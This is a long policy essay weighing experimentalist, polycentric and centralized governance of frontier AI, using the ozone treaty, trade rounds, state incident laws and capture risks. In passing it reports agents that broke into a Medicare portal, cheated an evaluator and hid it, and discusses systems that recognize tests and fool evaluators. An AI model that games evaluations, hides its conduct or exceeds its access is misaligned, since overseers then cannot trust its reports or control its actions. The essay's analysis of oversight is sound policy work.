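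4. These people report their results, and their peers review them. Expert committees followed the trials sector by sector, and governments reported production and trade each year.
5. The parties regularly revise both goals and methods. They reassessed the controls at least every four years, added chemicals to the list and gave extensions where substitutes proved hard to find.

Asthma inhalers show how the later steps worked. Inhalers used an ozone-depleting gas to push the medicine into the lungs, so an abrupt ban could have harmed patients. The committee consulted doctors, drug companies and device makers country by country. Once firms had invented safe alternatives, it warned the industry that a ban on the old inhalers was coming. Charles Sabel and David Victor tell this story in Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?*

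The threat of a worse outcome kept parties cooperating. De Búrca and colleagues call such an outcome a "penalty default", which none of the parties wants and which takes away most of their control. For the ozone regime, it included trade sanctions. Sabel and Victor stress that help came first. A fund paid for by rich countries covered nearly all of developing countries' compliance costs, and only countries that persistently refused to improve were threatened with exclusion from markets. In an interview with Brookings (2022), a US think tank, Victor described the method as "decentralized experimentalism and then a centralized review to figure out what works".

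The center can be very small. A 2007 study found only six to eight program officers in the protocol's secretariat, including its two heads. But they worked under a binding treaty, with a regular meeting that could tighten the controls and the possibility of trade penalties. So the best-known success of experimentalism supports a small center that leaves the bodies around it a lot of freedom, and is poor evidence for many bodies without a center.

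One success may not show that experimentalist governance would work elsewhere. De Búrca and colleagues expressly did not evaluate how well it works. The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni, in *We need political not technological innovation*, finds it concerning that Sabel and Victor rely mainly on Montreal, and asks why its lessons have done so little for the climate in three decades. Green (2021) argues that experimentalism will achieve little on climate until governments deal with the conflict between winners and losers. That conflict was easier in Montreal's case because DuPont, a leading producer, made most of its money from other chemicals and stood to profit from the substitutes. A company whose main product is a frontier model is in a very different position.

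### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

De Búrca and colleagues hypothesize that experimentalist governance needs four conditions to thrive. One is that governments cannot write a complete set of rules and monitor compliance with it. Frontier AI easily meets this condition because the systems change faster than most legislatures can act.

Even with many separate bodies, governments must agree on basic principles. De Búrca and colleagues describe a "Goldilocks Zone" between too much agreement and too little. The Bletchley Declaration suggests that governments have some limited agreement about frontier risks. It may be too limited, since Guo and Zhang found that official texts in Europe, the United States and China associate "safety" with quite different things.

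Civil society must help set the agenda or solve the problems. For AI, civil society would include academic researchers and independent testers, who can contribute only if developers give them access.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Experimentalism is likely to fail if key actors can block decisions and nobody can threaten them with a worse alternative. The threat of losing access to a large market might put this kind of pressure on a company, but it is hard to think of a comparable threat to the United States or China.

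Parts of the cycle already exist. According to *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), signatories to the European Union's code of practice that have the riskiest general-purpose models must meet the "state of the art" in safety and security. This goal is open-ended because what it requires changes as methods improve. California lets each developer choose its methods by writing its own safety framework, which it must then publish and follow.

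The missing part is organized review. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, sees the EU's AI Act as one experiment among several. He expects regulators to watch one another and copy selectively, with Europe learning from others about as much as it teaches them. This forecast is plausible, but it describes a looser process than the five steps, one in which a regulator can copy a popular rule that doesn't work. Under the full cycle, each jurisdiction would submit its results in a common format, and reviewers from elsewhere would question them before the parties revised the shared goal. A developer that refused to take part would face a strict fallback, such as a ban on release without prior approval.

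### Three state laws as an experiment

Three US states are about to regulate the same frontier developers in somewhat different ways. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027, and Illinois will add independent audits in 2028. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also surveys foreign laws, describes the California and New York texts as nearly identical. New York's penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations, while California's are capped at $1 million. But California is stricter on timing in the most urgent cases, requiring a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

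Near-identical laws with different deadlines are a weaker natural experiment than they look, because the largest developers will mostly have to obey all of them. A company that has told New York about an incident within 72 hours has little reason to wait another 12 days to tell California. Companies will probably meet the stricter deadline in both states, which leaves researchers no slower group for comparison. Researchers could compare 2026 with 2027 instead, but the AI systems will have changed as well.

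It may also be more useful to study how long discovery takes than how long the reporting deadline should be. In the Medicare case, discovery took 54 days, and the Australian government heard about the incident on day 84. It would have heard by day 69 with a deadline of 15 days from discovery, and by day 57 with a deadline of 72 hours, a difference of 12 days.

Whether a report meets a deadline also depends on when the reporting period begins. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. A July report would be far too late under either deadline if the period began at the first sign of trouble, but it could be on time under both if the period began when the company understood what had happened.

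To learn anything from these laws, the states would need records like these:

| Question | What to record | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a shorter deadline bring earlier warning? | When the incident began, when staff first saw signs of it, when they understood it and when the state heard | Developers, with auditors checking their logs |
| Does earlier warning reduce harm? | What officials did with the report, and when the harm stopped | State agencies and the victims |
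| Are fast reports reliable enough to act on? | False alarms and later corrections | State agencies |
| Do developers report everything they should? | Incidents that auditors find before they see the developer's list | Auditors |

The last row matters because a rise in reports could mean either more incidents or more honesty. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake, and they solve it by comparing two catches. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents and the auditors find 15, of which 10 are also on the developer's list. The auditors found half of the reported incidents, so their 15 are probably about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 30. The two lists contain 25 different incidents, so about five are on neither list. This works only if the searches are independent. Auditors who look where the developer tells them to will mostly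 find what it has already reported, and the estimate will be too low.

To find out whether audits themselves make developers safer, Illinois would need some developers without audits. It could audit half of them in the first year and the rest in the second, but each group would have only a handful of companies, and one bad year at one of them could decide the result. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty, because human institutions differ in their members, resources and history as well as their rules. It proposes studying rules on populations of AI agents, where researchers can hold most other things constant. That could teach us a lot about how to organize AI agents, but probably less about how a company responds to a regulator.

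The states may not be able to do this work alone. Policymakers there often lack technical expertise and resources, according to *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy. They may also be reluctant to try. Future Earth's *Can bottom-up climate action save the day?* observes that politicians are often unwilling to pay for independent evaluation that might embarrass them. A small joint office could do the analysis if the states agreed on one definition of an incident and let it see confidential reports. Similar offices abroad would help by adding cases, because no single institution or country sees enough incidents to recognize every new pattern of risk, according to the UN's scientific panel, as reported in Shang (2026), *联合国人工智能小组评估美国智能体“越界”事件*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Learning from decentralized rules therefore seems to require collecting some of the evidence in one place.

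### Variety is not an experiment

Trying different rules in different places teaches governments little unless someone collects the results. In *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel treat regime complexes and experimentalist practices as separate modes of governance, and most AI governance today is closer to a regime complex. Writing about climate policy, Sabel and Victor call bottom-up organization without direction and discipline "a recipe for churning and inaction". The Paris Agreement looks experimentalist because it lets countries set their own targets and review them periodically, but its rules prevent the intrusive scrutiny that would reveal which policies work. In an earlier policy brief, Sabel and Victor urged governments to build mechanisms for such scrutiny.

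Others think governments should accept fragmentation as normal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* calls it a reality rather than a failure, and predicts that the companies that learn to navigate it will shape AI's future. The article is about how places such as banks and hospitals adopt AI, and its argument is quite persuasive there. Banks and hospitals need different rules, and officials can usually correct a bad rule before the damage spreads far. None of this applies straightforwardly to catastrophic risk. One can also expect fragmentation to last, as Cihon and colleagues did, without thinking it works.

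It is hard to say whether dividing governance among many bodies works, even for climate change, where the idea has a longer record. Cole (2015), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, sympathized with the approach but wrote that nobody had yet given sufficient reasons to expect better results from it, and he tried to supply them.

### Recent proposals for advanced AI

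Most proposals for polycentric oversight of AI focus more on who should act than on how anyone would learn from the results, but Rosenbacke and colleagues go further. They want several partly independent centers, each able to apply a kind of pressure that the others can't. For example, legislatures can attach conditions to defense budgets, while a developer can publish the name of the person with the power to stop a training run. Their plan starts with voluntary publication, moves to a contract that lets an outsider halt certain actions, and ends with a law.

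Their most useful addition may be to have developers publish how long each new generation of systems took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The proposal doesn't define a safe ratio between the two, but if checking kept falling further behind, outsiders would have an early sign of trouble. They could also compare the figures across companies and countries, and peer review needs common measures of this kind.

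Rosenbacke and colleagues also looked at fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to start small. But many of their examples, such as the football referee and the pre-flight checklist, lasted, and we don't know how many rules that began the same way failed.

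*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes dividing governance between levels, on the model of American federalism. It calls for international coordination on existential risks and on preventing catastrophic concentrations of power, but would let societies experiment with much of the rest. Matthijs Maas, one of Cihon's co-authors, thinks institutions in the existing regime complex have room to experiment and learn from one another. Chesterman, who reviewed Maas's 2025 book on the subject, considers this a very "glass-half full" view at a time when international law has so little legitimacy.

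### When one error is irreversible

If a single mistake with a frontier system could kill millions of people or permanently end human control, governing by trial and error seems reckless. According to beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*, the UN panel's preliminary report described a related problem, which is that policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear it may be too late to act. De Búrca and colleagues thought experimentalism unlikely to thrive where conflict over who gains and loses is substantial, penalty defaults don't work, and the harm from a poor response is great and irreversible. They list these circumstances together, so it is unclear whether they thought irreversibility would be enough by itself.

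Defenders can reply that societies can learn from tests, lesser incidents and near misses rather than from the catastrophe itself. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, points out that people in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage dangerous systems partly through incident reporting and independent scrutiny. The Hugging Face breach was a chance to learn this way, because it was a real incident that operators stopped.

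The reply is strong if lesser failures are much more common than irreversible ones. If one serious failure in a hundred is irreversible, there is a 95% chance (0.99⁵) that at least five lesser failures will come first. If one in ten is irreversible, the chance is only 59%. Nobody knows the proportion, and it could rise as systems become more capable, so the number of lesser failures so far is a poor guide to how many more will come before an irreversible one.

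People also have to notice a warning and agree on what it means. OpenAI needed about two months to understand the signs inside its own systems, and outsiders then disagreed about the lesson. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, blame a failure of corporate oversight and want more attention to corporate liability. They accuse the panel of treating the incident mainly as a technical problem of AI systems with the wrong goals. They exaggerate the contrast a little, because the panel's own immediate lesson was that the company had neglected basic cybersecurity. But the two readings suggest different remedies, and a regulator that picked the wrong one could believe it had reduced the risk when it hadn't. Comparing similar incidents at several companies would help show which reading is right, which is a good argument for organized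 peer review.

Tests are also limited because AI systems, unlike aircraft, may learn how investigators think, so lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. The agents in this incident cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and the panel doubts that today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

Experimentation therefore seems reasonable for deadlines, audit methods and the format of safety reports, where a bad choice wastes time but can be reversed. It is much harder to defend for decisions to train or release a system that might cause irreversible harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over such decisions means being able to stop them beforehand. This favors a common minimum that every jurisdiction must meet, but it doesn't by itself favor a single world authority. Several national regulators could each have the power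 to stop a dangerous system, and a central body that misjudged one could approve it for every country at once.

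## Which arrangement is slower, more brittle and easier to capture?

Critics of a central body worry that one wrong approval would apply everywhere, and they also expect the body to take years to create and to adapt badly once it exists. They think companies or powerful governments could control one institution more easily than ten. Supporters can point to a treaty that governments signed within nine months, and to ways a scattered system can fail or come under the influence of a few actors.

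### How long negotiations take

The usual evidence for slowness comes from trade. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts averaging 26%. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Cihon and colleagues compare these two rounds. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long?* also gives figures for the six rounds in between.

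| Round | Start | Months | Members | Average tariff cut | Cut per year of talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva I | 1947 | 8 | 19 | 26% | 39% |
| Annecy | 1949 | 8 | 20 | 3% | 4.5% |
| Torquay | 1950 | 8 | 33 | 4% | 6.0% |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 16 | 35 | 3% | 2.3% |
| Dillon | 1960 | 10 | 40 | 4% | 4.8% |
| Kennedy | 1963 | 42 | 74 | 37% | 10.6% |
| Tokyo | 1974 | 74 | 84 | 33% | 5.4% |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 91 | 125 | 38% | 5.0% |

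The GATT rounds got longer as membership grew, but the first was exceptional. The second had one more member and lasted just as long, but cut tariffs by only 3%. The Uruguay Round cut tariffs slightly more per year of talks than the second round did, with six times as many countries and a much wider agenda. The figures are rough (those for the first five rounds cover only US tariffs), but they suggest that comparing the first round, in 1947, with the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, exaggerates how much extra members slow negotiations.

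Regional trade deals are better evidence because there are more of them. Rose and Moser (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 agreements from 1988 to 2009. Negotiations took 28 months on average, and significantly longer when more countries took part, especially countries from different regions.

This is an argument against large memberships rather than against centralization itself. Five governments could found a central body for frontier AI, and a fragmented system could include a treaty with 150 parties. Talks are also likely to be slow, according to Cihon and colleagues, because a few states hold most of the technology and companies know much more about it than governments do. Those conditions would hold back any agreement that includes those states, whatever institution hosts it.

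Governments may also sign a treaty long before it has legal force. They negotiated the Kyoto Protocol in three years and then needed another eight to bring it into force. Separate bodies will usually produce the first rule sooner because the quickest can act alone. But the last important jurisdiction may take as long to act as a treaty would, and a rule in one country does little about a developer in another.

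### Treaties and the pace of AI

AI changes quickly compared with any of these negotiations. The evaluation organization METR measures this change by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon on mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, during one year of negotiation. The trend is a poor guide over a period as long as the 91-month Uruguay Round, for which it implies growth of about 40 million times.

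The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. With a change of that size, time horizons would still grow between 8 and 13 times in a year. The time horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be biased if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

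A tenfold rise in time horizon is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Horizons on real work may also be shorter than METR's data suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from those data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure was also growing more slowly than the trend predicted. The speedup may be uneven too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds it concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer.

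If the time horizon rises tenfold during negotiations, a treaty that names a specific capability or test score could be out of date before anyone signs it, though catastrophic risk will not necessarily have risen tenfold. Other rules stay useful for much longer. A duty to report an incident within three days, for example, makes as much sense for a stronger model as for a weaker one. Domestic legislators have the same difficulty with technical rules, and they can also be slow. Colorado spent two years passing, delaying and replacing its AI law. Cihon and colleagues add that if negotiators take too long, leading developers may establish their own practices, which then become the norm.

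### The Montreal Protocol as a fast treaty

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the best evidence that treaties need not be slow. Formal talks began in December 1986, and dozens of countries met to sign the agreement nine months later, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, told the Senate that the protocol imposed real short-term costs to prevent dangers that were still theoretical, not proven. Governments that want to act on AI before a catastrophe would also need to accept such costs before the dangers are proven.

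Nine months understates how long the process took, however. Governments had set up a negotiating group on ozone in 1981, according to the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, and adopted a framework convention in 1985. The United States and some Nordic countries had already banned the chemicals in most aerosols, as The Foreign Service Journal (2010) recounts. The protocol entered into force in January 1989, almost eight years after the negotiating group was set up.

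Robert Reinstein, a US negotiator, recalled in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' memories, that the talks went "very, very slowly". The United States wanted to limit each country's consumption of the chemicals, while the European Community wanted to limit only production, which would have favored its exporters. Over dinner and beer, Reinstein and a European counterpart came up with the idea of limiting both. Neither had permission to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it.

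Reinstein also recalls that developing countries, including South Korea, were basically absent. The official record lists South Korea, Egypt, Kenya and Mexico among the participants, so he may mean they took little part in the bargaining. If so, the treaty was agreed quickly partly because two parties could settle the main dispute. AI also has two dominant powers, but unlike the United States and the European Community, they are strategic rivals.

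The treaty's design saved time too. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) left the procedure for handling violations to the parties' first meeting and allowed them to tighten limits on listed chemicals without a new treaty. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority could bind all parties, provided it represented at least half of total consumption. By 1990 they had turned a planned 50% cut into a complete phase-out.

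This suggests that a central body can take a long time to found but then make decisions fairly quickly. Even the quick procedure took about a year, though, because proposals had to circulate six months before the meeting and decisions normally took effect six months afterward. A body that set technical limits for frontier AI would need to move faster, perhaps by delegating the details to experts.

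### Do all the parts have to fail at once?

Cihon and colleagues argue that a central body makes many issues depend on one institution. If it fails badly, it could discredit later and better proposals, and if it survives without achieving much, it may block them. A decentralized system would fail in the same way only if all its institutions broke or stopped innovating at once. This holds if any one of the institutions can do the necessary work alone, but not if each is responsible for a different part of the world and a failure in one place harms everyone.

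Suppose three bodies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system, independently of the others. If every system must pass all three, the chance that they all miss a dangerous one is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If each body instead guards a separate jurisdiction with one dangerous system in it, the chance that at least one body misses its system is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

One central body that had to review all three dangerous systems would also miss at least one of them 49% of the time, if its errors were independent. Separate jurisdictions do worse than a central body when a developer can choose between them. A company with one dangerous system could apply to each regulator in turn until one approved it, which again would work 49% of the time, compared with 20% if there were only one regulator.

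It is also probably too optimistic to assume that the three bodies make independent errors. If they use the same tests, a flaw in the tests will mislead them all. Suppose such a shared flaw has a 10% chance of occurring, and each body still misses 20% of dangerous systems overall. Then half of each body's misses come from the shared flaw, and the results change as follows.

| Arrangement | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
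|---|---|---|
| One body reviews one dangerous system | 20% | 20% |
| One dangerous system must pass all three bodies | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Each of three bodies reviews a different dangerous system | 49% | 37% |

The shared flaw makes the triple check about twelve times more likely to fail. Adding a fourth or tenth regulator would hardly help, because the failure rate could never fall below 10%. In the last row, sharing tests reduces the chance that at least one body fails, because misses tend to happen together, but raises the chance that all three fail at once.

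AI testers could easily share a flaw of this kind. A system that behaves well because it recognizes it is being tested may fool every tester that uses similar tests. Common standards make results easier to compare, as organized peer review requires, but they also make testers more likely to make the same errors. As a compromise, regulators could agree on what to measure and how to report it, but develop some tests separately and keep those secret from one another.

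Multiple checks also block more safe systems. If each body wrongly blocks 10% of safe systems, again independently, three bodies in a row will block about 27% of them. Companies and governments would then press for weaker checks. Merging institutions to save money conflicts with keeping several to catch errors, at least for the same task.

Today's arrangement has both patterns. A company that sells a model worldwide has to satisfy several regulators, so a careful regulator can catch what another missed, though only some of them review models before release. A system that a company uses internally may come under only the rules of the company's home country. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal, so no Australian regulator could review it first. A central body could add protection here if it checked systems alongside the national regulator instead of replacing it.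 If their errors were independent and each had the same 20% miss rate, the two together would miss 4%.

### Lobbying one body or many

A company may also get a dangerous system approved by influencing the regulator. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, which lowers their costs and raises the value of success. Many bodies are harder to influence at once, but companies and rich governments can afford to send people to every meeting, while their critics cannot. Cihon and colleagues make both points but don't say which effect is larger.

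Which arrangement is easier to capture depends partly on what the lobbyists want. A company that needs approval from three bodies to release a system would have to win over all three. If approval in one jurisdiction is enough, it can concentrate on the weakest. A company that wants to block a new rule in a body that works by consensus needs to persuade only one member government.

Cihon and colleagues illustrate capture with undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization (WHO) during the 2009 influenza pandemic. The WHO declared a pandemic that June, some governments bought large stocks of vaccine and antiviral drugs, and the virus turned out milder than many had feared. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticized the WHO for a lack of transparency about its decisions and its advisers' possible conflicts of interest. A journalistic investigation in the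 British Medical Journal that year reported that some experts who worked on the WHO's guidance had taken money from drug companies that stood to gain from it.

The WHO's review committee of outside experts reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance, but it faulted the organization for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret during the crisis and for weak procedures on conflicts of interest. Together, the inquiries show that the WHO was open to capture and that outsiders could not tell whether it had been captured. They don't establish that drug companies caused the declaration, so the claim of "undue corporate influence" is stronger than this evidence supports.

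The case also supports having more than one institution. The Council of Europe had no authority over the WHO but could still question it in public. In a 2011 article that Cihon and colleagues cite, the legal scholar Abigail Deshman calls this "horizontal review between international organizations". A central AI body would need similar outside critics, with enough expertise and access to documents to judge its decisions.

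There is less evidence of capture by AI companies. They sat on the OECD's expert group in its early years, and Chesterman writes that many attendees saw the 2025 Paris summit, which replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action" in its name, as more of a trade show for AI than a forum on managing it. He adds that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. This shows that companies had access and that the tone changed. To show capture, researchers would need to compare drafts with what companies asked for and find changes that governments had no good reason to make.

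Industry access can also improve an agreement. Reinstein had people from the chemical industry sitting behind him in the ozone talks, and when another delegate suggested controlling every form of a solvent, they could tell him at once that one form did not harm the ozone layer. He considered industry an equal partner. He also recalled that Benedick believed European negotiators were protecting a British company that did not yet have substitutes. If Benedick was right, a company can influence an international agreement through its own government's negotiators, without lobbying an international body. Officials at an AI body would depend on developers even more, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret. They could reduce this dependence by hiring their own technical staff, limiting staff moves between the body and the industry, and disclosing their meetings with companies.

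### A central body with too much power

Some people fear a strong central body even if companies never capture it. To control catastrophic risk, it might need to inspect any large data center and stop any training run. Whoever directed it could favor one country's developers, learn their rivals' secrets or keep those rivals out of the field. If the body also built its own frontier systems, few outsiders could check it. Cihon and colleagues observe that the qualities that give an institution political power can also make its capture more harmful.

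The danger depends on which powers the body has. A panel that writes reports could mislead governments but could not coerce them. An inspectorate could misuse information, and a body that could enforce limits everywhere would be the most dangerous. States could divide these powers so that inspectors report violations, other institutions decide how to respond, and courts can review those decisions. This would slow the response to an emergency, so the body might also need a narrow power to order short pauses that lapse unless its members confirm them.

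Voting rules could protect members from one another, though they may protect the strongest most. The Montreal Protocol required majorities both of countries and of consumption, so that small users could not outvote large ones and large users could not act alone. If an AI treaty used the same formula with computing power in place of consumption, the United States alone could block any decision and China could not, because the United States has three-quarters of the capacity in the largest known AI clusters. China would be unlikely to accept this, and the United States would be just as unlikely to accept a rule of one country, one vote.

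A few companies already decide what to build and when to release it, so leaving things as they are would not disperse this power. Someone who worries about concentrated power should therefore compare a central body with those companies and their home governments. A central body is better on this count only if its members can, in practice, remove its leaders and overrule its decisions.

### Lock-in and its remedies

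Lock-in means that an early institutional choice persists because it is hard to change later. Members who benefit from the original rules can refuse to change them, and staff, companies and other institutions build plans around them. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the International Labour Organization, which struggled in the 1990s to change who takes part and how it makes rules.

Separate institutions can also lock in mistakes, because they copy one another. Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol borrowed the approach of setting targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, whose negotiators had taken it from a convention on air pollution. Most countries still frame their Paris Agreement pledges this way. If every other country copied one early AI safety law, its mistakes could last in the same way, even without a central body to enforce them.

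Lawyers and political scientists have proposed several ways to keep rules adaptable, and each has a drawback.

- A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless members renew it, so supporters of an outdated rule have to defend it. Opponents of a useful rule, however, need only delay its renewal. This suits a technical limit better than a duty to report incidents.
- Scheduled renegotiation obliges members to reopen the rules at fixed times. The ozone treaty required expert panels to convene at least a year before each review and reviews at least every four years, which would be far too slow for frontier AI.
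- Modular design keeps a stable core agreement and puts details in parts that members can add or replace separately. The risk is that states join the easy parts and skip the demanding ones.
- Principles-based rules state the result that developers must achieve and leave the method open. They age well, but they are harder to enforce, and a company can argue that almost anything it does meets them.

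Some of these remedies could make capture easier, because members who can quickly tighten a rule may be able to loosen it just as quickly when a powerful company or government asks. The Montreal Protocol partly dealt with this by making one important cut hard to cancel. Its 50% reduction would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Further cuts needed the same majority of parties but only half of consumption. An AI treaty could go further by letting a small expert committee tighten a safety limit within weeks, but requiring a large majority of members and a published explanation to relax it. The committee could be wrong, as developers would probably object, so a quick tightening should also lapse unless the members confirm it.

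## Can one body hold the leading AI powers and companies to strict rules?

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and stricter rules usually attract fewer members. This problem is severe for frontier AI because two states have most of the computing power and one of them, the United States, rejects international authority over AI. Both might accept a few narrow rules, but a body with strict and wide-ranging powers would currently have to start without the United States, its most important potential member.

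### What the Paris Agreement gave up

Cihon and colleagues argue that every multilateral agreement trades breadth (how many states join) against depth (how strict its obligations are). They say this dilemma is worst for a central body, which needs both. They cite the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change as an example of lost depth.

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and the negotiators of the Paris Agreement expected the Senate to reject binding emission cuts. They therefore chose a structure called pledge and review, in which each government sets its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. Governments are legally required to submit targets and reports, but not to meet the targets. This allowed President Obama to join the agreement without asking the Senate.

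The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, while the weak obligations stayed in place for everyone else. Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff between strict obligations and wide membership. Suppose a strict treaty makes its members cut emissions by 40% but attracts only states with half of the world's emissions, so it cuts the total by 20%. A weak treaty that gets a 15% cut from states with 95% of emissions reduces the total by about 14%, or 12% if a member with 15% of the world's emissions later leaves. But if the strict treaty attracted only states with a quarter of emissions, it would cut the total by just 10%. Nobody knows how many states would have accepted a stricter Paris Agreement without the United States, so it is hard to say whether the negotiators chose badly.

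A president could join a weak AI agreement in the same way, and the next president could leave it as easily. US policy on AI has reversed this fast even without a treaty. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. Chesterman recounts that the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on advanced chips.

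### Clubs, universal bodies and a critical mass

One alternative is a small club with strict rules. To grow, it has to offer members something that outsiders can't get, or penalize those who stay out. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would put a tariff on imports from countries outside it. An AI club could offer access to chips, models or markets.

The United States already offers such benefits, but for other purposes. At a June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains, a senior State Department official urged partnerships among free-market economies in place of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Washington could attach safety conditions to partnerships like these, but the declaration the official presented called for governments to treat AI mainly as an opportunity.

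The opposite approach is to create a universal body with weak rules and hope that they become stricter later. Chesterman notes that human rights norms spread partly because their supporters deliberately put wide participation ahead of deep obligations. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but its two main binding covenants did not enter into force until 1976.

A critical-mass regime starts with enough states to make a difference, then admits others and tightens its rules as it grows. Cihon and colleagues observe that successful regimes, such as those for trade and ozone, tended to become broader and deeper. They also discuss another version, which splits the subject into separate treaties. For military AI, these could cover testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that a powerful state could ratify some and refuse the rest. Some scholars defend the US-backed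 Asia-Pacific Partnership on climate on similar grounds, because it got non-binding commitments from states that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

Narrowing the subject can also ease the trade-off between strict rules and wide participation. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that states should begin with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Such a ban could be both strict and nearly universal, because most governments have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. It would not address loss of control, which is much harder to separate from ordinary work on more capable systems.

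### Which members matter most

The table uses the UN scientific panel's figures for 2025 to compare memberships. It adds up the shares held by each group's members of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and of the 107 notable AI models released that year.

| Members | Computing power | Notable models |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 90% | 88% |
| Every state except China | 85% | 67% |
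| United States alone | 75% | 55% |
| Every state except the United States | 25% | 45% |
| China alone | 15% | 33% |
| Every state except those two | 10% | 12% |

A body without the United States would include at most a quarter of the computing power, even if every other country joined. The new organization in Shanghai has this problem. CERRE recommends that the EU and middle powers such as Britain, Canada and Japan build a common alternative to the American and Chinese models of governance. Such a group could influence how companies behave in its markets, but it would have at most a tenth of the computing power.

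These shares are only a rough guide to risk. They leave out secret clusters and count a minor model the same as the best one. China's share of models is about twice its share of computing power, so computing power alone may understate China's importance. CERRE expects that AI could become a commodity, which might spread power among more companies. An agreement between two states would then cover a smaller share each year.

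Some states matter because they can withhold key technology. The Netherlands and Taiwan host the companies that dominate advanced lithography and chip manufacturing, respectively, and their cooperation would make it much harder for an outsider to catch up. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, so a universal body inside the UN system would have trouble including it.

### Why 90 percent may not be enough

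When a harm builds up slowly, rules that cover 90% of the activity causing it solve most of the problem. If the states responsible for 90% of emissions stopped emitting, the remaining states would cause roughly a tenth of the damage, whichever states they were.

A single AI developer, by contrast, might cause a catastrophe alone. Suppose that all frontier projects together carry a 10% risk of catastrophe each year, and that each country's share of this risk equals its share of computing power. If the United States and China eliminated their shares, 1% a year would remain. This is the same nine-tenths reduction as in the climate example, but the world would still face about a 40% chance of catastrophe within 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and the catastrophe would be just as severe. The remaining risk could also be higher than 1% a year, since a careless project with few chips may be more dangerous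 than a careful one with many.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the result depends on whoever does least. Eradicating smallpox was another, since any country that still had the disease could reinfect the others. The United States and the Soviet Union both contributed, and the effort succeeded. But every country wanted to be rid of smallpox, and no government hoped to gain an advantage by keeping an outbreak going.

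A central body can still delay dangerous capabilities if some countries or companies stay outside it. If an outsider has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and the amount needed for a given capability halves each year, the outsider would reach that capability about 3.3 years after the leader could have. Members could use those years to prepare defenses or try to persuade the outsider to join. The delay disappears if a member publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because anyone with enough hardware can then run it.

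### What governments say they would accept

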